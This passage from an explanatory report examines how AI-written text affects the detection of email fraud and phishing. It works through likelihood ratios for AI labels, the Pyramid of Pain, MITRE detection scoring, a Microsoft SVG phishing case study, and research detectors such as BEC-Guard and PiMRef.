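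Honest use of AI can be very common in academic writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates from changes in word frequencies that 89 per cent of the papers in PMC, a large archive of biomedical research, had some AI help by the end of 2025. Even if every fraudulent paper used AI, an AI label on a biomedical paper would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only 1.12 for fraud.

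For email in 2026, Exclaimer's *AI is creating a trust gap in American business email* reports a survey of 1,000 US adults in which 65 per cent use AI in some part of their communications and 12 per cent use it to soften a difficult message. These are shares of people, not messages, so someone who asks a chatbot for help once a month counts as much as someone who uses it for every email. Exclaimer sells business email software, so it has an interest in the subject. Still, with numbers like these, it would be surprising if only one in twenty honest business emails had involved AI.

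The table shows how much this matters. In every case the odds before the label are 20 frauds per million honest emails.

| Honest emails that AI helped to write | Odds after an AI label, if AI helped with 14% of frauds | Odds after an AI label, if AI helped with 56% of frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56 per million | 224 per million |
| 10% | 28 per million | 112 per million |
| 14% | 20 per million | 80 per million |
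| 24% | 12 per million | 47 per million |
| 50% | 6 per million | 22 per million |

When AI helps with 14 per cent of frauds and 14 per cent of honest emails, an AI label doesn't help a defender tell them apart. If the share of honest emails is higher and the share of frauds stays the same, an AI label is evidence that an email is honest, and a filter that blocks AI-written mail will block honest emails at a higher rate than frauds. If AI helps with 24 per cent of honest emails, the share in corporate press releases, the odds of fraud after an AI label fall to 12 per million, and the emails labelled "human" are the slightly riskier group.

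The likelihood ratio can change even if nobody changes the filter, because it depends on two rates of adoption, and either can shift within months. A company that measured a ratio of 2.8 last year would have to sample its own mail again to find out whether the ratio is still above 1.

Fraudsters will use AI more too, and that could make the "human" label the useful one. If AI wrote 99 per cent of frauds and 90 per cent of honest mail, a "human" label would cut the odds of fraud to a tenth. However, an attacker could get that label by writing the email without AI or copying one from before 2022, so it would stop being reassuring as soon as anyone relied on it.

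The label is most useful against spam, because spam is common and AI writes much of it. If half of a company's incoming mail were spam, and AI wrote 5 per cent of its honest mail and, as estimated, 51 per cent of its spam, the label would be about ten times as common on spam as on honest mail. Roughly ten out of eleven labelled emails would then be spam. But a filter that blocked every labelled email would also block one honest email in twenty, which few companies would accept.

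### What errors do to the ratio

All of this assumed a perfect filter. A real detector makes two kinds of error, and both pull the ratio towards 1.

A detector might catch 90 per cent of AI text and wrongly flag 5 per cent of human text. If AI is used in 14 per cent of frauds and 5 per cent of honest emails, the detector flags 16.9 per cent of frauds (0.14 × 0.90 + 0.86 × 0.05) and about 9.3 per cent of honest emails (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05). Frauds are then 1.8 times as likely as honest emails to be flagged, compared with 2.8 times for a correct label. The odds of fraud after a flag fall from 56 to 37 per million. More than half of the honest emails it flags were written without AI.

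That example assumes a detector works equally well on AI text from fraudsters and honest senders. But a fraudster who expects a filter has a reason to disguise AI text, while a bookkeeper who has a chatbot tidy a reminder does not. The humaniser that Karr and colleagues tested got at least 96 per cent of AI abstracts past the two commercial detectors. Suppose a detector still catches 90 per cent of honest senders' AI text but only 4 per cent of fraudsters' disguised text, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human text. It would flag 1.4 per cent of frauds and about 5.5 per cent of honest emails. The ratio of these rates is 0.26, so a flag lowers the odds of fraud from 20 to about 5 per million.

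A correct AI label can mislead a defender even when honest people use AI less than criminals do, if the honest people are more open about using it.

### When it does matter whether AI was involved

The label is weak evidence of email fraud mainly because so many honest people write with AI. It is strong evidence where honest use of AI is rare.

Cloned voices are the clearest example of a case where a correct AI label would be strong evidence of fraud. A chief executive hardly ever phones the accounts department in a synthetic copy of their own voice. Suppose one honest call in 100,000 uses a cloned voice, perhaps because the caller can no longer speak, and 10 per cent of fraudulent calls do. The likelihood ratio is 10,000. If 20 calls in a million are fraudulent, a correct label raises the odds of fraud to about 1 to 5, a probability of about one in six.

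But if a detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of real voices, the ratio would drop from 10,000 to about 10, because almost all the honest calls it flagged would be real voices mislabelled as AI. A small error rate does the most harm in the cases where a correct label would help most.

Part of the harm of a fabricated intimate image is that it is synthetic. A person who appears in one may need to prove that the event never took place, and only a judgement about how the image was made can do that. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, reports that a 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems designed to generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026.

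A correct AI label doesn't show whether an image is abusive. Most synthetic images are harmless, and sharing a real intimate photograph without consent is also abuse. A platform needs to know who is in the picture and whether they consented.

Investigators may want an AI label for *attribution*, or working out who is behind an attack. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* argues for treating traces of AI in malicious emails as leads. (Threat hunting is the search for attacks that automated alarms have missed.) Such traces can be much more specific than a general verdict that AI wrote something, especially in malicious code. But millions of people use the same few chatbots, so a chatbot's style points to a model, not a person.

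Sometimes a clue that has little to do with AI is more useful than an AI label. Baker and Cartier describe phishing emails that still contained the placeholder "##victimdomain##" because the software had failed to fill in the target's details. An investigator could use a distinctive placeholder to connect emails built from the same template, whether or not AI wrote it.

### Counting AI-related crime

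Governments also need the label to see how crime is changing. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints marked "AI Related" and $893 million in losses from them. These make up about 2 per cent of the year's roughly one million complaints and 4 per cent of its $20.9 billion in losses.

In these figures, "AI Related" is a descriptor, not a type of crime. According to a note on IC3's statistics page, descriptors concern the medium or tool behind a crime, are used only for tracking, and become available only after another crime type has been selected. So the bureau first records what happened, such as business email compromise, and then adds the AI label. A defender could sensibly work in the same order.

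The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. The type of crime probably explains most of the difference, so these averages don't establish that AI doubles what a fraud earns. According to iTnews, $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. The average loss in an investment complaint in 2025 was nearly $120,000.

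The count also depends on what victims notice. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes the 22,364 as complaints that mentioned AI. The large gap between the FBI's 1 per cent for business email compromise and the 14 per cent from Hao and colleagues supports iTnews's inference that most victims can't tell when AI played a part, though the first is a share of money and the second a share of messages, so the two needn't match. If the FBI's figure rises next year, part of the rise may come from people who have learned to mention AI.

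### Marking duties under EU law

The last use of an AI label is legal. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' output, including text, in a form that software can read. Under this year's amendment, systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older systems had until 2 December 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026), so the duty now covers both.

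Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, notes that the rules also apply to US companies whose AI output reaches users in the EU, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The accompanying code of practice calls for several layers of marking, and for those who use the systems to label deepfakes and certain AI-generated text.

These rules are meant to inform people. In the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, says the guidance on Article 50 helps citizens know when they are interacting with AI. Someone who reads a news article or watches a video of a politician may reasonably want to know whether AI was involved, even if nobody is trying to steal anything.

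As a fraud signal, a legal mark would probably be worse than the perfect label at the start of this section. The honest bookkeeper will use an ordinary chatbot from a company that obeys the law, and the chatbot will mark the payment reminder. The fraudster can avoid or remove the mark, as the previous section explained. Suppose AI helps with 30 per cent of both fraudulent and honest emails, so a perfect label would carry no information. If the mark survives in 80 per cent of the honest AI-written emails but only 20 per cent of the fraudulent ones, its likelihood ratio is 0.25. A mail filter that treated the mark as a warning would flag honest emails at four times the rate of fraudulent ones.

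## Choosing signals that AI use does not change

A victim cannot see an attacker asking a chatbot for help. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), part of a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, warns that this is hard to detect and suggests looking for behaviour that may follow from the AI use, such as phishing.

A good signal is much more common in attacks than in legitimate activity (a likelihood ratio well above 1), and remains so when attackers use AI. Bad spelling must have lost much of its value as a warning, because chatbots correct it for free. A request to pay a supplier through an unfamiliar bank account is still a useful warning, because a fraudster gains nothing if the payment goes to the supplier's real account.

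### A procedure

A defender can sort signals on paper before collecting any data:

1. Write down the steps that the attack has to complete, from first contact to payoff. Leave out anything that attackers often do but could skip.
2. For each step, list the traces it leaves where the defender can see them, such as in email headers, login records or payment files.
3. For each trace, estimate what it would cost an attacker to remove or fake it, first without AI and then with AI. Count money, time, skill and any damage to the attack itself.
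4. Keep the traces that are expensive in both estimates.
5. Check how often those traces also appear in harmless activity.

In the timber case, the fraudster has to reach the clerk, pass for the supplier, get the money into an account they can draw on, and move it before anyone notices. Polite English helps but isn't necessary, while the payment has to go to an unfamiliar account.

The cost is estimated twice because a trace that AI does not affect can still be a poor signal. For example, changing their IP address costs attackers almost nothing with or without AI.

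### The Pyramid of Pain

David Bianco, a security specialist, proposed ranking clues by how hard they are for an attacker to change. He published the idea in March 2013 in a blog post and its sequel, *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013). The security company Mandiant had just released a report on a hacking group with suspected links to the Chinese army. Bianco noticed that people were mostly discussing the long list of the group's domain names, although the report also described more than 40 of the group's tools.

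His Pyramid of Pain has six levels. From the bottom up, they are:

- *File hashes.* A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash.
- *IP addresses.* Attackers can switch these with very little effort.
- *Domain names.* Someone has to register and pay for these, but many sellers ask few questions.
- *Artifacts.* These are distinctive traces on a network or computer, such as an odd string of text that a tool sends to every website it visits. The attacker has to work out what gave the tool away and fix it.
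- *Tools.* An attacker who can no longer use a tool has to find or write another and learn to use it.
- *Tactics, techniques and procedures.* These are the attacker's ways of working. An attacker who loses them has to learn new behaviour or give up.

In the sequel, Bianco combined the pyramid with the Cyber Kill Chain, a model of the phases of an intrusion. He advised defenders to take one threat, sort its clues by phase, rank the clues within each phase by their level on the pyramid, and mark the ones they already detect. The procedure above is largely his, but it adds a second estimate of the attacker's effort to account for AI.

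AI has probably moved "tools" down the pyramid by making them easier for attackers to replace. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes a North Korean group, Coral Sleet, that uses AI coding tools to write, refine and rebuild parts of its malware. Losing a tool was painful in 2013 because attackers had to find or build a replacement and learn to use it. AI can now do some of that work, though Microsoft gives no figures for the time saved. Attackers' ways of working seem to have changed less. According to Microsoft, after a break-in they mostly use AI to speed up what they already did.

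Estimating these costs takes judgement. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) grades the cost of changing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. The grades depend partly on money, since renting a server costs more than registering a domain name. They also depend on whether the change would break the attack, since a web page that secretly mines cryptocurrency needs its mining code. A change may also attract suspicion, for example if an attacker sends more tweets than 99 per cent of users in order to shift some other measurement.

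A feature can also be harder to change in one direction than the other. Adding a genuine Microsoft digital signature to a malicious program is much harder than removing one. When Chen and colleagues built such grades of difficulty into a detector of spam links on Twitter, their best version made evasion 10.6 times as hard by their own measure. But assuming a more capable attacker generally lowered accuracy and raised the false-positive rate, and it didn't always make the detector harder to evade.

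### Scoring a detection rule

In 2023 MITRE, the US non-profit that runs ATT&CK, turned the pyramid into a scoring method called Summiting the Pyramid. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives each detection rule a level from 1 to 5:

| Level | What the rule relies on |
|---|---|
| 1 | Values that an attacker can change at will, such as a file name |
| 2 | Traces of a tool that the attacker brings |
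| 3 | Traces of a tool that was already on the victim's system |
| 4 | Behaviour common to some ways of carrying out the technique |
| 5 | Behaviour that every way of carrying out the technique requires |

A letter after the number records where in the computer the evidence comes from, because attackers find it harder to avoid sensors deep in the operating system.

The Center's example is a rule for AdFind, a program that can list the accounts and computers on a Windows network. The rule fires when a program called adfind.exe starts with certain commands. The commands are at level 2 because changing them would mean altering the program's source code. But the rule scores only 1, because an attacker can evade it by renaming the file, which takes seconds. If the rule instead checks the original file name stored inside the program, the attacker has to edit or rebuild the program, and the score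 rises to 2. A coding assistant would make that edit easier too, so a defender worried about AI should probably aim for level 3 or higher.

Under the general rule in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables*, a detection that requires both A and B has the lower of their two levels, because the attacker only has to avoid the easier one. If either A or B is enough, the detection has the higher level, because the attacker has to avoid both.

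A rule can score at a high level and still produce too many alerts to be useful. Intruders often create a scheduled task so that Windows will run their program again later. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Build a Robust Detection* identifies two sets of entries in the Windows registry, the system's settings database, that appear no matter how someone creates the task. A rule that watches them scores 5, but it would also raise an alert whenever ordinary software or an administrator creates a task, which happens all the time. The guide therefore chooses a Windows event that scores 4, although it misses tasks written directly into the registry.

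It then excludes tasks known to be harmless, identifying them by the command they run rather than by name, because an intruder can give a task a name on the approved list.

The newest version separates these two qualities. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) calls resistance to evasion "robustness" and the ability to tell attacks from harmless activity "precision", as the word has been used so far. The method also counts how many known ways of carrying out a technique the rules can detect, so if they catch two of eight, coverage is 2/8. This count matters more when attackers have AI, because Microsoft has seen them use it to work out which ways of keeping their access are least likely to set off alerts.

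### Actors, behaviour and content

Bianco and MITRE wrote about break-ins, and *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) makes a similar distinction for disinformation on social media. *Manipulative actors* knowingly deceive and hide who they are. *Deceptive behaviour* covers the techniques, such as networks of automated accounts, that make a few people look like many. *Harmful content* is the message itself.

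François observed that public debate in the United States had concentrated on actors, technology companies on behaviour, and governments on content. In her view, governments focused on content because anyone can see a post, while outsiders can rarely identify who is behind it or see patterns across a campaign. Similarly, the clerk with the timber invoice can read its wording but cannot see the forty near-identical invoices that the same account sent to other firms.

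Content is also the signal AI changes most easily. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in 2019, it said it did so because the people behind them had coordinated and misrepresented themselves, not because of what they posted. Facebook could therefore have made the same decision if a chatbot had written every post.

François's scheme has no separate category for context, such as whether a supplier has changed banks before, though context may be the most useful evidence when checking payments.

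### A phishing file that AI probably helped to write

On 18 August 2025 Microsoft detected a campaign to steal passwords from organisations, mostly in the United States. The attackers had taken over a small business's email account and used it to send emails that looked like file-sharing notices. The attached file was called "23mb – PDF- 6 pages.svg".

An SVG image file is made of text and can contain a program that runs when someone opens it. This one began with code for a completely transparent business chart. The real instructions were encoded as a long run of words such as "revenue", "operations" and "shares", which a script translated back into working code. The script sent the victim's browser to a page with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. A fake sign-in page would very likely have come next, but Microsoft blocked the campaign before seeing one.

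The attackers had to deliver the email to many people, get the malicious code past scanners, bring each victim to a page they controlled, collect a password there and sign in with it. Microsoft lists five signals that caught them, some of which would have been much harder to avoid than others.

**Self-addressed email.** The sender and visible recipient were the same address, and the attackers hid the real targets in the BCC field. AI didn't help them with this, because it involves no writing. But they could easily have avoided the signal by sending each target a separate email.

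**A misleading file type.** The attackers wanted a file that could run a script but looked like a PDF. However well AI wrote the script, the file was still an SVG with a misleading name. But a filter that relied on the file type would soon have become outdated. In Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026, SVG files were the most common way to deliver phishing with a CAPTCHA in February, but made up only 7 per cent in March, when PDFs were the most common.

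The script led to a domain that Microsoft had already linked to phishing. Using AI to write a convincing page doesn't change the domain's history. The attackers could have registered a new domain, though, which is why domain names rank low on Bianco's pyramid.

Losing the servers behind the domains may hurt attackers more than losing the domains. In March 2026 Microsoft, Europol and others disrupted the hosting of Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing pages. Many fewer targets could then reach a working page. Emails leading to its pages also fell by 15 per cent that month, but this is weaker evidence because the volume had fallen by 54 per cent in January and risen by 44 per cent in February. The service partly recovered by moving to other hosts.

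**Disguised code.** Microsoft had never seen this disguise before, so a search for known disguises would have missed it. The signal was the presence of any disguise. AI can keep producing new disguises, but each one still has to hide the instructions and then decode them, and if an attacker removes the disguise, scanners can read the code. This was probably the hardest of the five signals to avoid. Its weakness is that honest programmers also disguise code, for instance to protect it from copying.

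**Suspicious behaviour by the website.** The site tracked visitors' sessions and collected details that identify a browser. Phishing sites can use this information to show a harmless page to a security scanner and the fake sign-in page to a victim. Removing these functions would make the site easier to inspect, whether a person or AI wrote the code. Advertisers also identify browsers this way, so this signal needs to be combined with others.

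All five signals remained detectable despite the use of AI, but only the last two were closely tied to something the attackers needed. Microsoft credits the combination and doesn't say how often each signal appears in harmless email, so outsiders can't calculate the likelihood ratios. Microsoft also chose to publish this case because its product worked, so the case can't show how many similar campaigns got through.

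The last step would have been the hardest to disguise. To use a stolen password, the attackers would have had to sign in to someone else's account, probably from a device its owner had never used. Microsoft's list of protections includes an alert for a risky sign-in after a possible phishing email.

### Signals that padding can't hide

The invisible chart uses an old trick. More than twenty years ago, researchers showed that spammers could get past filters by adding words common in legitimate email. With AI, attackers can produce this padding with almost no effort and tailor it to each target.

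*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes two defences. The first, which is the approach taken so far, is to use only features that attackers find hard to change. Gimenez and colleagues consider this hopeless for scanning malicious files, because padding can change almost any feature of a file. The second is to use features that an attacker can increase but not decrease, with a score that never falls when a feature rises. Such features include counts but not proportions. If a chatbot adds three friendly paragraphs to the timber email, the proportion of sentences about payment falls, but the number of new bank accounts mentioned is still one.

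The drawback is that harmless features no longer count as evidence that a file is safe. One earlier detector of this kind lost about 13 per cent of its detection rate. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents a way to avoid most of that loss when scanning Android apps. Ordinary detectors in effect add up the evidence from all of an app's features, so enough harmless ones can cancel the malicious ones. The paper's system, MalSets, scores every feature on a set of learned scales and keeps only the highest value on each scale. Extra features can raise those values but never lower them, and the final score never falls when the values rise.

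None of the five types of attack that the team tried got past MalSets, which also performed as well as the best ordinary detectors when nobody was attacking. But those attacks only added material, so an attacker who removes or disguises the malicious part could still succeed.

### Letting an AI trace in without depending on it

The phishing file also contained signs of its probable author. Microsoft's AI assistant, Security Copilot, picked out five:

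- function names made of plain English words with random characters on the end, such as "processBusinessMetricsf43e08"
- an over-engineered structure with many repeated blocks
- wordy, generic comments in formal business language
- a thorough but formulaic disguise
- formal markup that the file didn't need

Nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI, but Microsoft considers it likely and argues that traces of AI use can themselves become detection signals. Its 2026 article gives other examples, such as emoji ticks and crosses that mark success and failure in the code. According to MITRE ATT&CK, analysts believed that a language model had generated the LazyWiper malware because of its nonsensical comments.

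The clues are not very stable. In the 2025 analysis, a *consistent* naming pattern counted as a sign of AI, while the 2026 list includes *inconsistent* naming. These may be different habits, but a rule built on either would need frequent revision. An attacker can also have a model rename the functions and delete the comments in seconds.

Under MITRE's rules for combining clues, adding an AI trace can make a detector worse. If the detector requires both the trace and suspicious behaviour, it drops to level 1, because an attacker can evade it just by cleaning up the code. If the trace alone is enough to trigger an alert, the detector will flag honest programmers who use AI assistants.

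A safer design treats the trace as a small multiplier on the odds that a file is malicious. Suppose AI-like code appears in 30 per cent of malicious attachments and 20 per cent of harmless ones that contain scripts, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The filter blocks a file when the odds reach 1 to 1. If the other signals put the odds at 20 to 1, the trace raises them to 30 to 1, but the filter would have blocked the file anyway. At 1 to 1,000, the trace raises them only to 1.5 to 1,000, and the file still passes. The trace changes the outcome only when the other signals put the odds between 2 to 3 and 1 to 1.

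Two precautions keep that range narrow. The filter shouldn't lower the odds when the trace is missing, because attackers can easily remove it. It should also count Copilot's five signs as one, because they probably come from the same model's tendencies, and treating them as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

The defender can then remove the trace from the calculation and count how many verdicts change. If no verdict is allowed to change, the trace can still help after the verdict, for example by linking blocked files that probably came from the same campaign.

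### Signals sorted by what AI does to them

The table sorts signals by how much easier AI makes them to fake. "Measured" means researchers tested the effect. "Observed" means investigators have seen attackers use AI this way but have not measured how much it helps. "Reasoned" means the entry follows from how the attack works.

The entries at the bottom are all based on reasoning, and two of them need qualifying. Attackers sometimes control a genuine account, as in the Microsoft case, and AI that is better at breaking in would make one easier to get. Microsoft has also seen AI-altered photos in forged identity documents, which could make it easier to open bank accounts to receive stolen money. But however many accounts a fraudster opens, none will be the one that the building firm has paid for years.

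| Signal | What AI does to the cost of faking it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar | Makes it cheap | Observed: Microsoft reports that attackers use AI to remove errors and write fluently in other languages |
| Style and persuasion | Makes it cheap | Measured: in the tests by Chen, Wu and colleagues, most combinations of persuasion tactics stopped marking out phishing once AI did the writing |
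| Variety between messages | Makes it cheap | Observed: Barracuda found attackers using AI to write several versions of one email |
| Personal detail | Makes it cheap | Measured: in the study with 7,700 participants, emails that an LLM tailored using web searches drew far more clicks than generic phishing |
| Look-alike domain names | Makes it cheap | Observed: Microsoft reports that attackers generate them automatically |
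| Timing of messages and replies | Makes it cheaper | Reasoned: software can answer at any hour, and there are signs that other sender behaviour is becoming less reliable too |
| A persona's history | Makes it cheaper | Observed for CVs, photos and daily work messages, which Microsoft has seen North Korean workers fake; reasoned for an account's age, which AI can't backdate |
| Control of the supplier's real domain or mailbox | Barely changes it | Reasoned: good writing doesn't give an attacker the password |
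| Destination of the money | Barely changes it | Reasoned: the fraud fails unless the money reaches an account the fraudster can use |
| The access finally sought | Barely changes it | Reasoned: a thief of data has to reach the data; Microsoft's observation that AI mostly speeds up existing methods after a break-in fits this |

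## Detecting fraudulent messages, calls and payment requests

Victims of business email compromise reported $3.05 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, across 24,768 complaints, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). The average is about $123,000 a complaint, so catching a single message is worth real effort, but that message is hard to find among all the others. Researchers were working on this problem before chatbots could write a convincing email, and several of their detectors rely on sender history and context, which a chatbot doesn't directly change.

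### Ranking clicks by how unusual they are

In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (2017), Ho, Sharma and colleagues tried to detect emails that lure a chosen employee to a fake sign-in page and steal their password. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the US gave them logs of about 370 million emails from March 2013 to January 2017. The laboratory knew of fewer than ten such attacks among them, while a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would have raised about 370,000 false alarms.

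For privacy reasons the logs left out the text of the emails, so the detector could not use content signals at all. It examined an email only when somebody clicked on a link in it, and it took four measurements of each click. Two describe the website: how often anyone at the laboratory had visited it before, and how long before the email arrived the first visit took place. The other two describe the sender, and they depend on the kind of impersonation:

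| What the attacker does | What the detector measures about the sender |
|---|---|
| Uses a colleague's name with a different address | On how many earlier days this name and address appeared together; in how many weeks the name sent email every working day, a sign that people know and trust it |
| Invents a new name and address | On how many earlier days the name sent email; on how many the address did |
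| Sends from a colleague's hijacked account | How many employees have logged in from the city where the sender logged in; how often this employee has |

The detector then compares each click with every other click from the past month and gives the click a point each time it is at least as suspicious on *all* the measurements. Analysts start with the clicks that have the most points and investigate as many as they have time for.

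Suppose we compare three clicks on emailed links using two measurements. Click A leads to a site with 2 earlier visits, and the email came from an address never seen before. Click B's email also came from a new address, but its site has had 5,000 visits. Click C leads to a site with 40 visits, and its email came from an address seen on 12 days. A is at least as suspicious as B and C on both measurements, so it earns one point for each. B and C earn none, because B has the busier site and C has the more familiar address. The method therefore gives low scores to the many harmless emails that are odd in only one respect.

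Standard anomaly detection treats anything rare as suspicious, even when it suggests that nothing is wrong. For example, it would flag a remote worker who logs in every day from a town where no colleague lives. With the same measurements and 10 alerts a day, three standard methods found 3 or 4 of the 19 known attacks, while the new method found 17. The best standard method would have needed 91 alerts a day to find as many.

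The figure of 17 out of 19 probably overstates the detector's performance. Analysts found 12 of the 19 attacks only by going through alerts from earlier versions of the same system, so the list is likely to omit attacks that the system can't detect. In a fairer but small test, the detector caught six of the seven successful attacks in the laboratory's own incident records.

A later paper, *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019), reports that only one in 500 of the detector's alerts was a real attack. The laboratory could tolerate this because analysts dismissed 98 per cent of the alerts in about two seconds each, using only the subject, sender and link. A month's alerts took one person less than 15 minutes.

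Both missed attacks came from senders who were new to the laboratory. One of them also put its fake sign-in page on Dropbox, a file-sharing site with an excellent reputation, which made the website measurements useless. New senders are a hard problem because there are so many. About 40 per cent of the sender names in the logs appeared in only one email. If the detector had flagged every new name that never became a regular correspondent, it would have raised more than 1.1 million alerts. When staff looked at a sample of these emails, they found conference invitations, software trials and replies from help desks. Even among familiar names that had sent more than 100 emails, 52 per cent had used more than one address.

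### Checking the sender's name against the company's own mail

A detector that is triggered by someone clicking a link can't catch the timber invoice, because the fraudster only needs the clerk to pay it. In a random sample of 3,000 business email compromise attacks, Cidon and colleagues found that about 60 per cent contained no link. The largest group, 47 per cent, asked for a bank transfer. Another 12 per cent only tried to start a conversation, for example by asking whether the recipient was free for something urgent.

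The BEC-Guard detector has been part of a Barracuda product since July 2017. It is designed to detect outsiders who pose as an employee, with one stage that analyzes email headers and another that analyzes the text.

An email's header lists the sender, the recipient and the address for replies. BEC-Guard learns from a company's past email which addresses each employee writes from. An email with the chief executive's name but an unknown address is suspicious, and so is one whose reply address differs from the sender's address. Both can also occur in legitimate email, because employees sometimes use personal accounts, an outsider can share an employee's name, and services such as LinkedIn send notifications in employees' names.

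The text stage examines the emails that the header stage has flagged. If an email has no link, a classifier compares its words with those of past emails that people have labelled, giving more weight to rare words. If it has a link, another classifier uses how common the linked site is and where in the text the link appears. Using two stages made the system practical to build, because fewer than one email in 50,000 was an attack and people had to label only the small share that the header stage had flagged.

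Cidon and colleagues tested BEC-Guard on mail from several hundred organisations, including more than 4,000 attacks. Its precision was 98.2 per cent, and it raised one false alarm for every 5.3 million emails. A million emails would contain at most about 20 attacks, and BEC-Guard would raise about 0.2 false alarms. The Berkeley detector would raise about 38 alerts on the same mail, nearly all of them false. The BEC-Guard figures are the vendor's own measurements, but they show that a detector can be precise even when attacks are very rare.

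AI can't help an attacker much against BEC-Guard's header stage, since fluent English doesn't make an unknown address familiar. The text stage is more vulnerable because it was trained on emails that people wrote before 2019. BEC-Guard raises an alert only if both stages find a problem, so under MITRE's rule for combined detections, it is only as hard to evade as the easier stage. An attacker might evade it by having a chatbot phrase a payment request in new words. Barracuda retrains the classifiers every few weeks, which should help, but the 2019 results don't measure how much.

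BEC-Guard, as Cidon and colleagues describe it, would also let the timber email through, because the fraudster poses as a supplier, not an employee. The same header check would work for suppliers if the system learned their addresses too.

### When the account is genuine

Checking that a sender's name matches the address does little to detect phishing from a stolen account. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) looked for phishing from hijacked employee accounts in 113 million emails sent by people at 92 organisations. Its classifier found hundreds of phishing emails and raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails.

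The 2017 detector looked for the same attack in login records. A thief often signs in from a city that the account's owner and their colleagues rarely use, and the detector caught both hijacked accounts in its test. Using AI doesn't change where a login comes from, but an attacker can cheaply rent an internet address in the right city.

This approach also needs access to the right records. If a thief takes over the timber supplier's mailbox, the suspicious login appears in the supplier's logs, which the building firm never sees. The firm receives an email from the correct address, perhaps a reply in a real conversation about an order.

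### Comparing claims with known facts

These three detectors predate ChatGPT. Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *PiMRef*, designed theirs with AI-written phishing in mind and tested it on mail from as late as April 2026. Their starting point is that a phishing email usually makes at least one false claim that a computer can check, which is who sent it. PiMRef works in three steps:

1. A small language model picks out the words with which the sender claims an identity, such as "ACM CCS 2026" (a security conference). It also picks out any phrases that ask the reader to do something.
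2. The program looks up the claimed identity in a table that links 3,650 organisations to their 4,536 email domains. The lookup tolerates misspellings, so "payppall" still leads to PayPal.
3. If the sender's address is on none of the listed domains and the email asks for some action, the program flags it and gives the mismatch as the reason.

When an email claims only to come from a colleague, the program checks that the sender and the recipient share a domain. Removing this rule cut recall on one collection of phishing emails from 91 to 65 per cent. Dropping the condition that an email must ask for something raised the false-positive rate on ordinary mail from 1.2 to 13.8 per cent.

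PiMRef flagged 250 emails, or 0.28 per cent, in a larger collection of 90,155 harmless ones. Many were newsletters that an organisation had sent through another company, such as *Wall Street Journal* mail from dowjones.com. Liu and colleagues calculated that exempting the ten most frequent of these senders would remove 216 of the 250 false alarms.

PiMRef was tested on 14,672 personalised phishing emails that a language model wrote to 681 researchers, using their public profiles. The emails were not sent. PiMRef caught 86 per cent of them. SpamAssassin and Rspamd, two widely used spam filters, caught 22 and 42 emails respectively. A detector that uses GPT-4 to classify emails caught 76 per cent of the full set, but only 48 per cent of a sample of 500 after another model rearranged the text. PiMRef caught 81 per cent of the rearranged emails.

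The field results are encouraging but limited. Liu and colleagues took 2,850 emails that a university's spam filter had flagged between November 2024 and April 2026, and labelled 1,868 of them as phishing. PiMRef caught 80.5 per cent of these. Emails that the filter missed would have been a more useful test, but the collection includes only emails that it flagged.

The researchers also ran PiMRef on three volunteers' mail, 9,369 emails in all, and reported a precision of 90 per cent, which works out at 93 correct alerts and 10 false ones. But 87 of the correct alerts were for simulated attacks the researchers had sent. Without those, 6 of 16 alerts would have been correct, or 38 per cent. The number of false alerts is more informative than the precision. At the same rate, a firm that receives 10,000 emails a day would see about 11 false alerts a day.

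A local timber merchant is unlikely to be in a general table of organisations, but Liu and colleagues let companies add their own entries, and most companies already have a list of suppliers. PiMRef would then catch a fraudster who wrote from a look-alike domain, but not one who had hijacked the supplier's mailbox, because the identity and the domain would match. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend using sender history and controls on payment procedures against business email compromise.

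### What happens to detectors that read the text

The ten detectors that Chen and colleagues tested mostly judge wording. The team ran each detector as released, without further training, on public collections of messages by people and by AI. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of all four outcomes:

**MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))**

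TP (true positives) is the number of attacks caught, and FN (false negatives) is the number missed. TN (true negatives) is the number of harmless messages passed, and FP (false positives) is the number flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

A detector that catches 90 of 100 phishing messages and raises false alarms on 10 of 100 harmless ones has an MCC of 0.80. If it catches only 60 attacks with the same 10 false alarms, its MCC falls to 0.52. SecureNet, the best of the ten on human-written messages, had a similar drop, from 0.78 to 0.53. The MCC alone doesn't show which kind of mistake became more common, because a detector that still caught 90 attacks but raised 40 false alarms would also score 0.52.

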